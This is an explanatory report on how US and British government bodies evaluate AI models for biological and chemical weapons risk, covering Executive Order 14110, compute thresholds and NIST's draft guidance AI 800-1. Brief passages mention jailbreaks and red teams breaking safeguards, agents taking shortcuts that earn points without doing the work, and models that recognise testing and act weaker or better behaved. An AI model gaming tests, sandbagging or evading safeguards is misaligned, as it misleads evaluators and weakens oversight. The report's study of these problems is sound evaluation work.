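# NIST and national AI security institute work on biological AI evaluation

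## What government tests of biological AI measure, and who runs them

Since 2023 the US and British governments have tested AI models to find out whether they could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Two public bodies lead the work. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Both depend on companies agreeing to give them access, and neither can block a model's release.

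Making a biological weapon takes knowledge, materials and practical skill, and few people have all three. An AI model might supply some of the missing knowledge. It would also supply that knowledge to someone developing a vaccine, so banning models with biological knowledge would be a poor solution. Somebody therefore has to measure how much a given model helps, and whom it helps. Intelligence agencies are also concerned. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites an October 2026 speech in which Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, described rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons.

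### Two kinds of model

General-purpose models power chatbots and agents. Developers train them on broad data, mostly text and code, and people use them for almost anything. For example, if a student says their bread dough hasn't risen, the model will suggest that the water was hot enough to kill the yeast.

A specialized biological model learns mainly from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and analyzes, predicts or designs data of the same kind. A chemist might give one the sequence of an enzyme used in laundry detergent and get back sequences for twenty variants that should keep working in a hotter wash. Researchers often call the design models "biological design tools". Many of these tools cannot hold a conversation, and their output is of little use to anyone who cannot make the protein and test it.

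Specialized biological models need different tests from general-purpose models. A model that only reads and writes protein sequences can't answer exam questions, so testers compare its predictions with laboratory measurements, or make the proteins it designs and check whether they work. A general-purpose agent can also run a specialized model for a user.

### Capability, uplift and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do when nothing restricts it. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers can train them into the model or add them around it, as with filters that check requests and answers. People often confuse these three, but a good score on one is little evidence about the others.

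In a hypothetical evaluation, testers give a model 200 questions about laboratory biology. It answers 170 correctly (85%), while human experts average 120 (60%), so the model looks very capable. The testers then ask 100 people with no laboratory training to do a harmless task used in school kits, making bacteria produce a glowing protein. Fifty people may use only the internet, and 20 of them finish (40%). The other 50 may use the internet and the model, and 22 finish (44%). The uplift is the difference between the two groups' completion rates, or 4 percentage points.

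A model can beat experts on exam questions and still help beginners very little. This may be because the beginners could already find the instructions with one search, and those who failed had contaminated their samples, which better exam answers would not prevent.

Even the 4-point gain is uncertain. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15 points worse to 23 points better, so the model could be useless or very helpful. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points, the testers would need about 2,400 people in each group. The choice of comparison group can matter even more. If the people without the model had also been denied the internet, perhaps only 5 of the 50 would have finished. The model would then seem to add 34 points, though most of that gain would come from the search engine. Policy documents apply the same comparison to society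 as a whole when they refer to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow.

Suppose the public version of this model refuses 95 out of 100 requests that it should refuse, but only 30 when a tester rewrites them as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. These figures measure access, meaning how much of what the model can do is open to a determined user, but they don't measure its capability. Testers who want to measure capability are better off using a version with its safeguards switched off, because a score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a wrong answer.

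In December 2025 UK AISI published its first trends report, after testing more than 30 frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones). Two of its findings are useful, but neither measures uplift. According to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), the institute found that the models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology. Its testers could also still jailbreak every model, though this took them about 40 times as long as it once had.

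### The main kinds of test

Evaluators use five main methods, which differ a great deal in cost and in how close they come to the thing people fear.

- A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A computer can score it in hours, and the same questions work on every general-purpose model. It measures knowledge, and it goes stale once models get nearly everything right or once the questions leak into their training data.
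- In an agent task, the model gets a goal and some tools, such as a programming environment or a database, and works through many steps by itself. Testers score the end product or the progress towards it. They also have to check how the model got there, because models sometimes find a shortcut that earns the points without doing the work.
- Expert red-teaming puts specialists in front of the model for hours or days and has them try to draw out harmful help or break the safeguards. They find failures that no one had thought to write a question about. The result rests on their judgement, and another team might reach a different one.
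- A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who do not, as in the invented case above, ideally with chance deciding who lands in which group. It is the direct way to measure uplift, and it is slow.
- In a laboratory study, people do the physical work, using harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. An uplift study can take this form. For a specialized model, the equivalent is to make the molecule it designed and measure what it does. Nothing else tests whether good advice survives contact with a lab bench, and nothing else costs as much.

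At the US center, several teams work on such methods. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, the chemistry and biology team builds benchmarks and evaluates "biomolecular prediction and design", which are tasks for specialized models. Another team works on ways to score partial progress on hard agent tasks. NIST lists uplift studies under a third team, Applied Systems, and describes them as studies of productivity. That team also checks benchmarks for predictive validity, meaning whether scores predict anything outside the test, and the invented benchmark above would have done badly on that check.

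A low score can also be misleading, because a model that recognizes it is being tested could change its behaviour and look weaker, or better behaved, than it is. UK AISI studies whether models do this, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

### Advice, standards, results and law

Government work on these tests produces several kinds of document, which differ in how binding they are. A guideline is advice that a developer can ignore without breaking any rule. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guideline for running uplift studies. A voluntary standard is a specification that an industry agrees on, usually through a standards body, so that laboratories following it use the same methods and can compare their results. It binds a company only if a contract or a law refers to it.

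A test result describes one version of one model, on one date, with whatever access the testers had. It is not a licence, and a good result does not carry over to the next version. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines the implementation of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. The act legally requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to pass a government test for biological risk.

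NIST's work with AI companies is voluntary, and it does not regulate them. Its web page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026) describes its role as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and putting good practice to use. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, draws a contrast with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and then prescribes national standards. The US government does some testing of AI models, but no federal agency is responsible for setting safety standards that they must meet.

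### The US center

Both countries created their institutes around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The US institute came days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave NIST much of its early work on the subject. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned US AISI into CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name. The latest name follows an order by President Trump to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) traces that order through NASA's documents and systems. NIST now writes "SI" instead of "AI", and the term doesn't indicate how capable a model is.

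The center's mandate has changed much less than its name. When it was renamed in 2025, SSTI, a US organization that follows technology policy, listed the center's tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats them almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its other tasks are to assess foreign models and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

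Formally, the center is a research unit that reports to the director of NIST. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office too. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

The mandate does not give the center the power to demand a model or delay its release. Leading companies voluntarily bring it their most capable models before release. In August 2026, the White House finalized a separate framework for testing frontier models, which is also voluntary. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes it as a framework for testing hacking capabilities, which are distinct from biological ones. The public could not check this description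 against the text, which the White House had yet to release when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September.

### UK AISI

The British government presented its institute in a November 2023 paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's *About* page gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading models before and after launch, advises policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and studies both the dangers of AI and remedies for them. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It studies how well safeguards prevent misuse separately from what models can do.

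The same page lists the institute as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is out of date. The government merged that department with the Department for Business and Trade in July 2026, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much the institute gets to see. It claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The Star reported in May 2026 that its researchers receive no information about how top models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. The Commons committee says "AISI is not a regulator"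 and adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about how safe a model is. The ten gaps it found in the British framework include the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and the lack of powers to restrict or halt their deployment.

So ministers can only make requests of developers. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told them that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan also promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but the government does not yet seem to consider mandatory testing necessary. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according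 to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds argued that if Britain legislated alone, it might lose access to technology that other countries develop.

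## Executive Order 14110 and the tasks it assigned

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies to use powers they already have, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Most of Executive Order 14110 covers subjects unrelated to weapons, such as visas, workers and fake images. The parts on biology mainly required agencies to write guidelines, reports and similar documents. Only the reporting rules in section 4.2 put a duty on AI companies.

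### The biological tasks

The duties below come from the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), and the due dates count from the day of signing.

| Section | Lead agency | Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | Commerce, through NIST | Guidelines for red-teaming, and an initiative on benchmarks for harmful capabilities | 26 July 2024 | First draft of guidance on misuse risk, on the due date |
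| 4.1(b) | Energy | Testbeds and tools to evaluate several kinds of threat, including biological and chemical ones | 26 July 2024 | Expanded testbeds |
| 4.2(a) | Commerce | Mandatory reports from developers | 28 January 2024 | Survey on 26 January 2024, proposed rule in September |
| 4.4(a)(i) | Homeland Security | Report to the president on AI and weapons threats | 27 April 2024 | Report announced on 29 April |
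| 4.4(a)(ii) | Defense | Contract for a National Academies study | 27 February 2024 | Study published in 2025 |

NIST's main product was its draft guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1. Inside Global Tech's *Federal Agencies Continue Implementation of AI Executive Order* (2024) lists it among documents that the Department of Commerce released on the same day. Section 4.1(a) also required NIST to launch an initiative on benchmarks, with biosecurity as one focus. This task was easy to complete because the order set no deadline for producing a biological benchmark. In October 2024, US AISI issued a request for information on chemical and biological AI models, which the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) lists among the first year's results.

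The Energy Department had to build tools covering at least six kinds of threat. By July 2024 it had expanded its testbeds, facilities for running repeatable tests, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The testbeds were used to test for nuclear risk, according to the anniversary list from October. This is unsurprising because the department looks after the nuclear arsenal, but it leaves unclear how far the biological tools had progressed.

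Homeland Security's task came closest to regulation. The department had to consult AI laboratories and outside testers, work out which types of model might present chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and recommend how to oversee the training, publication and use of those models, including through requirements for safety evaluations. The order did not require anyone to adopt the recommendations. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), the resulting report recommended ways to reduce chemical and biological misuse of AI.

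Section 4.4(a)(ii) dealt most directly with specialized biological models. It required the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how generative models trained on biological data could increase biosecurity risks, and how AI could reduce them. They also had to consider the pathogen data that the government hosts or funds. The National Academies published the results in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Other sections of the order dealt with the screening of DNA synthesis orders and with security reviews of federal data that might help someone build a weapon.

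### What developers had to report

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for section 4.2(a). The act lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. Companies developing dual-use foundation models, or intending to, had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), how they protected against theft, and the results of their red-team tests.

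Until NIST finished its red-teaming guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use. This covered only tests that "the company has conducted", so a company that had run no biological tests had no such results to report.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began with a mandatory survey, then proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would notify the bureau each quarter of relevant work, including work planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, and the bureau would keep their answers confidential. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as not finalized in its entry under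 the same title (2024), based on a copy from November 2024.

### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model by five elements, all of which a model must meet. Two large specialized biological models are a good test of this definition. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues developed Evo 2, which reads and writes DNA sequences, and describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. ESM3 works on proteins, and its developers describe it in Biohub's *ESM3*.

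- The model must have learned from "broad data", a phrase the order doesn't define. Evo 2 learned from the DNA of bacteria, plants, animals and much of the rest of life, but from nothing except DNA. This is broad to a biologist and narrow to anyone thinking of chatbots.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns by predicting parts of the data itself, without people labeling examples. Both models do. ESM3, for instance, fills in hidden parts of proteins.
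- It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Evo 2 has 40 billion and ESM3 has 98 billion. Both also come in smaller versions, of 7 billion and 1.4 billion, that fall short.
- It must be useful "across a wide range of contexts". Evo 2 can predict the effects of mutations in DNA, RNA and proteins, and can generate whole bacterial genomes. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts both models in a general-purpose category alongside leading language models, while calling them "biology-specific". Whether biology alone is a wide enough range is again a matter of reading.
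- It must perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

The last element is the hardest to settle. The order's first example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use a weapon. Evo 2 hardly fits that description, since a beginner can do little with a DNA sequence. But the example follows the words "such as", so other serious risks count too. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, argued in a comment to NIST that biological design tools could let skilled people do more harm, which is a different danger from helping beginners.

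As a precaution against this, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes people, animals and plants) out of the training data. Brixi and colleagues then found, as they had hoped, no correlation between the model's scores and the measured fitness of proteins from viruses that infect humans. However, they also published the model in full, and the definition covers models that could easily be modified to have a dangerous capability. Safeguards that only stop users from reaching such a capability do not exempt a model from the definition.

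Both models meet the training method and size elements of section 3(k), but the other three elements are open to argument. Either developer would have had a decent case that the section did not apply.

### The two compute thresholds

Section 4.2(b) avoided this argument, at least temporarily. Commerce had to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the duty applied to any model above either of two thresholds for training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model:

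- more than 10^26 operations for models in general
- more than 10^23 operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data"

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would reach the general threshold in about 12 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

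The order gives no reason for the lower biological threshold, but a single threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed the biological models of the time. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts the largest model in its dataset, the Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, at about 6 x 10^23 operations, which is six times the biological threshold and well under a hundredth of the general one.

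A common rule of thumb gives the compute for a language model:

operations = 6 x parameters x training tokens

A token is one unit of data, which for Evo 2 is a single DNA letter. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust itself. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and saw 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 x (4 x 10^10) x (9.3 x 10^12) = about 2.2 x 10^24 operations

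This estimate is about 22 times the biological threshold and about 1/45 of the general one. It is approximate because researchers derived the rule for transformers, the design behind most chatbots, and Evo 2 has a different design. The approximation hardly matters at 22 times the threshold, but it could determine whether the smaller Evo 2 crosses it. That model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, so the rule puts it at 1.0 x 10^23 operations, almost exactly on the biological threshold.

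This test never applied to Evo 2, which appeared in February 2025, a month after the order's revocation. ESM3 appeared in June 2024, while the order was in force. Biohub gives ESM3's training compute as over 10^24 operations, more than ten times the biological threshold. By that figure, the reporting duty applied to ESM3, though section 3(k) arguably did not. Since Commerce treated submissions as confidential, the government would not have published any report on ESM3.

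Section 4.2(a) also limited the reporting duty for models to "companies", while the duty for computing clusters covered "individuals, or other organizations or entities" as well. Under a literal reading, a university or nonprofit institute could have trained a large biological model without reporting it, and such institutions train many of these models.

It is also unclear whether the biological threshold would have lasted. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) gives two triggers for the proposed permanent rule, a training run above 10^26 operations or a large cluster, and neither is a lower threshold for biology. But the Federal Register text says the bureau had included the order's technical conditions, which suggests the biological threshold would have stayed. It also says the rule was meant for dual-use foundation models that met those conditions, so the argument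 over section 3(k) would have come back.

### Is compute a sensible test for biological models?

The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, while every other test needs a finished model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to pick out models for closer attention, such as capability evaluations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise treats them as a way to identify models that need further scrutiny. A person can support government questions at 10^23 operations without believing that this much compute makes a model dangerous.

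There is also some evidence that scale improves biological models. ESM3's developers compared versions from 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters and found that the larger ones solved harder protein design problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order showed a reporting scheme is feasible to administer, but that the accuracy of the reports has not been tested against anyone trying to evade them.

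The main objection to a compute threshold is that useful biological tools can be very small. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) gives the example of RoseTTAFold, a popular model that predicts protein structures. It has 130 million parameters and was trained on eight graphics chips in four weeks. That took at most 3.7 x 10^20 operations, or about $10,000 worth of computing, which is about 1/270 of the biological threshold. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the top models built for a specific prediction, such as AlphaFold. A compute threshold is therefore more likely to cover protein language models, which aren't necessarily riskier.

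The word "primarily" creates a second gap. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, used more than 10^23 operations and was trained partly on protein databases. Most of its training data was text, so the biological threshold probably did not apply to it. Epoch AI points out that a model trained with 10^25 operations could be trained on every known protein sequence, around 7 billion of them, with those sequences still a minority of its data. It would fall below the general threshold and outside the biological one, but might match the smaller models that had to be reported.

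Fixed thresholds also become less selective over time, though how fast is disputed. In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimated that compute for biological models had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 a year over six years, and counted over a dozen models within a factor of ten of the threshold. At that rate, their successors would cross it in about a year. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, used a larger dataset of more than 360 models and found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021, followed by a notable slowdown. If growth did slow, the threshold would have stayed selective for longer.

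Finally, compute measures how much training a model had, not what it was trained on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls it only a high-level proxy for capability. For example, Evo 2's training compute is 22 times the threshold, and leaving some viruses out of its training data did not lower that figure, even though the model is weak on those viruses.

The threshold seems reasonable for deciding which developers to ask for information, but poor for judging which models are dangerous. It would have covered a handful of large models and missed the design tools trained with little compute. Lowering it enough to include RoseTTAFold would also have covered a great deal of ordinary academic work.

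### The 2024 National Security Memorandum

The order also called for a memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). The memorandum is much more specific than the order about who should test models for chemical and biological risks, and it separates classified from unclassified testing.

US AISI was responsible for the unclassified work and became the government's main contact for voluntary testing before and after release. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, it had to seek to test at least two frontier models before release to assess whether they could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons. In the same period, it had to issue guidance for developers on measuring such capabilities and checking whether safeguards work. It had to report its findings to the president within 270 days and every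 year after that.

Classified tests are useful because a realistic question about weapons may itself be secret. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and US AISI had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for classified tests. Among other things, they had to consider how to prevent anyone from mistaking the evaluations for weapons development, because a laboratory that checks whether a model can help make a weapon may look a lot like one that is making a weapon. The Energy Department also had 270 days to set up a pilot project with the expertise and facilities for classified chemical and biological tests.

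NSM-25 was broader than the order in one respect on specialized models. Federal agencies that released their own dual-use foundation models had to follow US AISI's safety guidance if the models were "substantially trained" on biological or chemical data. "Substantially" is a lower bar than the order's "primarily", and the order's lower threshold had not counted chemical data. But the NSM-25 requirement applied only to models that agencies developed themselves. For everyone else, the National Science Foundation had to bring universities and scientific publishers together to agree on voluntary practices for publishing biological and chemical models.

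### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His notice to Congress confirms this (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Some sources, including *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, instead attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179. That later order directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2025).

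The order was easy to repeal, although Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) had suggested six months earlier that a Trump administration would find this much harder if agencies completed most of the order's tasks first. But finished work outlasted the order. The Homeland Security report already existed, and the National Academies published their study in 2025. Testing at NIST also continued because it relied on voluntary agreements with companies. The Energy Department kept its testbeds but was no longer instructed to build biological and chemical tools for them.

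Once revoked, the order no longer required developers to report large training runs or biological red-team results, and its two compute thresholds no longer applied. The section 3(k) definition also lost its legal role, although NIST had already built its draft guidance around the term.

Trump left NSM-25 in place longer, until 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it. By then all of NSM-25's deadlines for chemical and biological work had passed. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether agencies finished the classified roadmap or the Energy Department's pilot project. The new memorandum is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence use quickly. Its public text assigns no task on chemical or biological testing, but it provides for a classified annex, which might include one.

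Three days before that, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for the voluntary testing framework that the White House finalized in August. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Executive Order 14110. Companies may give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. Because Executive Order 14409 selects models by their cyber capabilities, a model could be very good at biology and still fall outside it.

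Developers have kept building large biological models. In May 2026, 16 months after the order's reporting duty ended, Biohub, an institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released a new protein language model, a structure prediction model and a map of 6.8 billion proteins, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026).

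## NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk, AI 800-1

AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is NIST's guidance for developers on how to stop people from using large general-purpose models to cause serious harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (US AISI) wrote it to carry out a task in Executive Order 14110. US AISI released two drafts for public comment, the first in July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the order. The second draft is much longer, and its 16-page Appendix D covers chemical and biological misuse.

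The guidance is voluntary and covers only deliberate misuse. Weapons are one of its concerns, along with cyberattacks and sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

### The seven objectives

The second draft has seven objectives. Under each, US AISI suggests practices and lists documents that could show whether a developer had followed them.

1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the developer estimates what the new model will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use ("proxy models"). It then writes threat profiles, which set out who might misuse the model, for what task, how, and with what harm. For each profile it estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.
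2. Plan to manage misuse risk. The developer decides which safeguards each expected capability would call for, and what it will do if they turn out to be too weak.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary. The developer works out who might steal the weights, including its own employees. If a model is safe only while its weights stay secret, the developer should not build it until theft is unlikely enough.
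4. Measure misuse risk. Testers can start with cheap automated tests and move to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. They should get the best performance they can out of the model, because an attacker would too. A red team separately tries to get past the safeguards. If it works on a harmless substitute task, that task should be at least as easy as the real one, so that failure means something.
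5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment. The developer adds safeguards, checks that they work, estimates the remaining risk, and considers changing or delaying the release if that risk is too high. It can leave a margin of safety for tricks that people discover later.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse. The developer watches for misuse while protecting users' privacy, and plans its response. It also promises not to sue outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and pays rewards for the flaws they find.
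7. Disclose misuse risk management practices. The developer publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, without details that would help an attacker, and shares verified cases of misuse with other developers and incident databases.

The risk here is marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond the tools already available. Those tools include other AI models, so the baseline rises as models improve. Suppose 20% of beginners can complete some worrying task, and ten successive models each raise that figure by 2 percentage points. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the success rate doubled to 40%. Appendix D lists both baseline and marginal risk as factors to consider, but US AISI does not say how to combine them.

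### The threats in Appendix D

Appendix D separates states, which often have expert scientists and special facilities, from three kinds of non-state actor:

- an organized violent group with some funding and perhaps access to relevant facilities
- an individual with advanced scientific training
- a lone actor or small group with little expertise and few resources

The draft also names three broad scenarios. In the first, someone acquires or releases a known agent that spreads between people and could start an epidemic. In the second, someone targets a crowded place with a chemical agent or a noncontagious biological agent. The third involves an enhanced or entirely new agent.

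Developers are then meant to ask which barriers their model might lower. Technical barriers include the practical know-how that people normally pick up in a laboratory. Operational barriers include the need for money and equipment, and suppliers who check their customers. Motivational barriers are easy to overlook. A model could encourage someone to start a difficult project by making it look manageable, even if the model's advice was mediocre.

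Developers choose which scenarios to study in detail by weighing how severe the harm would be, how much the model would add, and how likely it is to help someone overcome a particular barrier. For example, a professional laboratory may already be able to make a known pathogen, so a chatbot would add little to its abilities, but it might add more to those of a beginner working alone.

Developers know their models and government agencies know about terrorists, but neither knows much about the other subject. US AISI therefore wants them to work closely together, with the government supplying suitable threat profiles. The draft gives no procedure for requesting a profile and leaves the details of this cooperation to possible "future work".

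### The measurements it recommends

Appendix D describes four kinds of test: question benchmarks, expert assessment, uplift studies and assistant task evaluations. In assistant task evaluations, the model gives practical guidance for a specific job and graders mark the answer against a rubric. Uplift studies can involve computer tasks, planning a whole project without doing physical work, or real laboratory work. US AISI considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert assessment because they measure what people can accomplish with the model.

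The guidance also sorts tests by how closely they resemble the misuse in question:

| Relationship to misuse | What the test involves | Use in Appendix D |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | Essentially the same task | Most reliable evidence, but often unsafe |
| Safe proxy | A harmless version needing the same skills | Usual substitute for dangerous laboratory work |
| Subtask | One hard step of a longer process | Second-best alternative |
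| Similar capabilities | A different task that draws on similar skills | Second-best alternative |
| Simpler task | Something clearly easier than misuse | Often little use |

A simpler task is useful only when the model fails it, since a model that can't do the simpler task presumably can't do the harder one. By early 2025 the best models often matched human experts on simpler tasks, and those results couldn't rule out that the models could do the harder ones too.

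Developers who can't afford a laboratory study may compare their model with one that someone else has studied. In Appendix D's example, model A has given people "sufficient uplift" in a laboratory study, model B scores much lower on troubleshooting questions, and B's developer concludes that B's risk is manageable. But if A gave people dangerous amounts of help, B could give less and still be dangerous. The inference works only if A's uplift was acceptably small and the questions predict laboratory results. US AISI itself warns that performance on one task may not be reliable evidence about another.

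AI 800-1 gives better advice on uplift studies. Participants should match the people in the threat profile, and testers should measure their skills at the start instead of relying on self-reports. Laboratory studies should allow several attempts, because people improve a lot after their first failures. Analysts should look at the best performers as well as the average, since a few people who do extremely well could matter more than a small average gain. NIST returned to the design of these studies in a separate draft in 2026.

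When tests disagree, US AISI recommends caution. It is particularly concerned about false negatives, where a developer wrongly concludes that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### Specialized biological models

The second draft has very little on specialized models. A footnote to its scope notes that people can misuse many smaller, domain-specific models, but leaves those models out. Appendix D describes specialized chemical and biological models as important potential sources of risk and says that testing them typically involves other approaches. It doesn't describe those approaches, but cites US AISI's October 2024 request for information on such models.

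The table of capabilities in Appendix D covers general-purpose models that operate a specialized biological tool themselves or help a person operate one. If a chatbot can run a protein design model for a user, the chatbot's developer should therefore test for this ability, but the developer of the design model gets no equivalent advice.

Some of the general advice also fits specialized models badly. One suggested safeguard is to filter data such as biological sequences out of the training set, which would leave a DNA model with no training data. The guidance has a gap in its coverage of very large biological models. ESM3, with 98 billion parameters, is hardly one of the "smaller" models in the footnote. If it counts as a dual-use foundation model, the seven objectives apply to it, but Appendix D has no tests for it.

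### One model from threat profile to release

A hypothetical company plans a more capable successor to the chatbot it sells and uses the current chatbot as its proxy model. The current chatbot explains laboratory methods well but is poor at working out why an experiment failed, and the company expects the successor to be much better at this. Its main threat profile is therefore a lone beginner whose experiments keep going wrong. If tests show that the successor helps such people substantially, the company plans to block dangerous requests and keep the weights private. It also restricts which employees can copy the weights.

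After training, the company runs a benchmark of 400 troubleshooting questions. The successor answers 312 correctly (78%), compared with 220 for the old model (55%) and an average of 240 for experts (60%). The company then runs a laboratory study using a harmless procedure, which it might have skipped if the score had been very low. Of 60 beginners with only the internet, 12 succeed (20%), compared with 18 of the 60 who also have the model (30%).

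The uplift is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points worse to 25 points better. US AISI recommends samples large enough to "rule out concerning effect sizes", but doesn't define a concerning effect. The company chooses 15 points, which its study can't rule out. Even if the difference stayed at 10 points, the company would need about 570 people in each group to rule out 15. It can't afford a study that large, so it assumes the model is dangerous without safeguards.

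A red team of outside specialists is given two weeks to break those safeguards and does so in four days. The company adds a filter, and a second team, also given two weeks, fails to break them. The company then judges the remaining risk acceptable. It releases the model through its own servers, gives detailed laboratory help only to users at institutions it has verified, and monitors how people use the model. It publishes a summary of its tests but keeps the threat profile private.

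A rival with identical results could decide that only a 30-point effect is concerning. It would conclude that its study had ruled out serious uplift, and it might then publish the weights. Both companies could claim to have followed the guidance. US AISI lets developers decide how much risk to tolerate, how many tests to run, what result should worry them and whether to release the model. Appendix D adds to this freedom because it mostly lists things that organizations "can" do.

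### What changed between the drafts

| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | Compare the model with other available tools when assessing impact | Part of the stated scope, and a theme throughout |
| Evaluation methods | Short recommendations | Adds Appendix C, on types of test, ways of grading and what each result can support |
| Specific threats | Weapons and cyberattacks among the examples | Adds Appendix D on chemical and biological misuse and Appendix E on cyber misuse |
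| Open models | Warns that publishing weights limits monitoring and is hard to reverse | Adds staged release and work with platforms that host models |
| Other organizations | Mentioned briefly | Suggested steps for eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |
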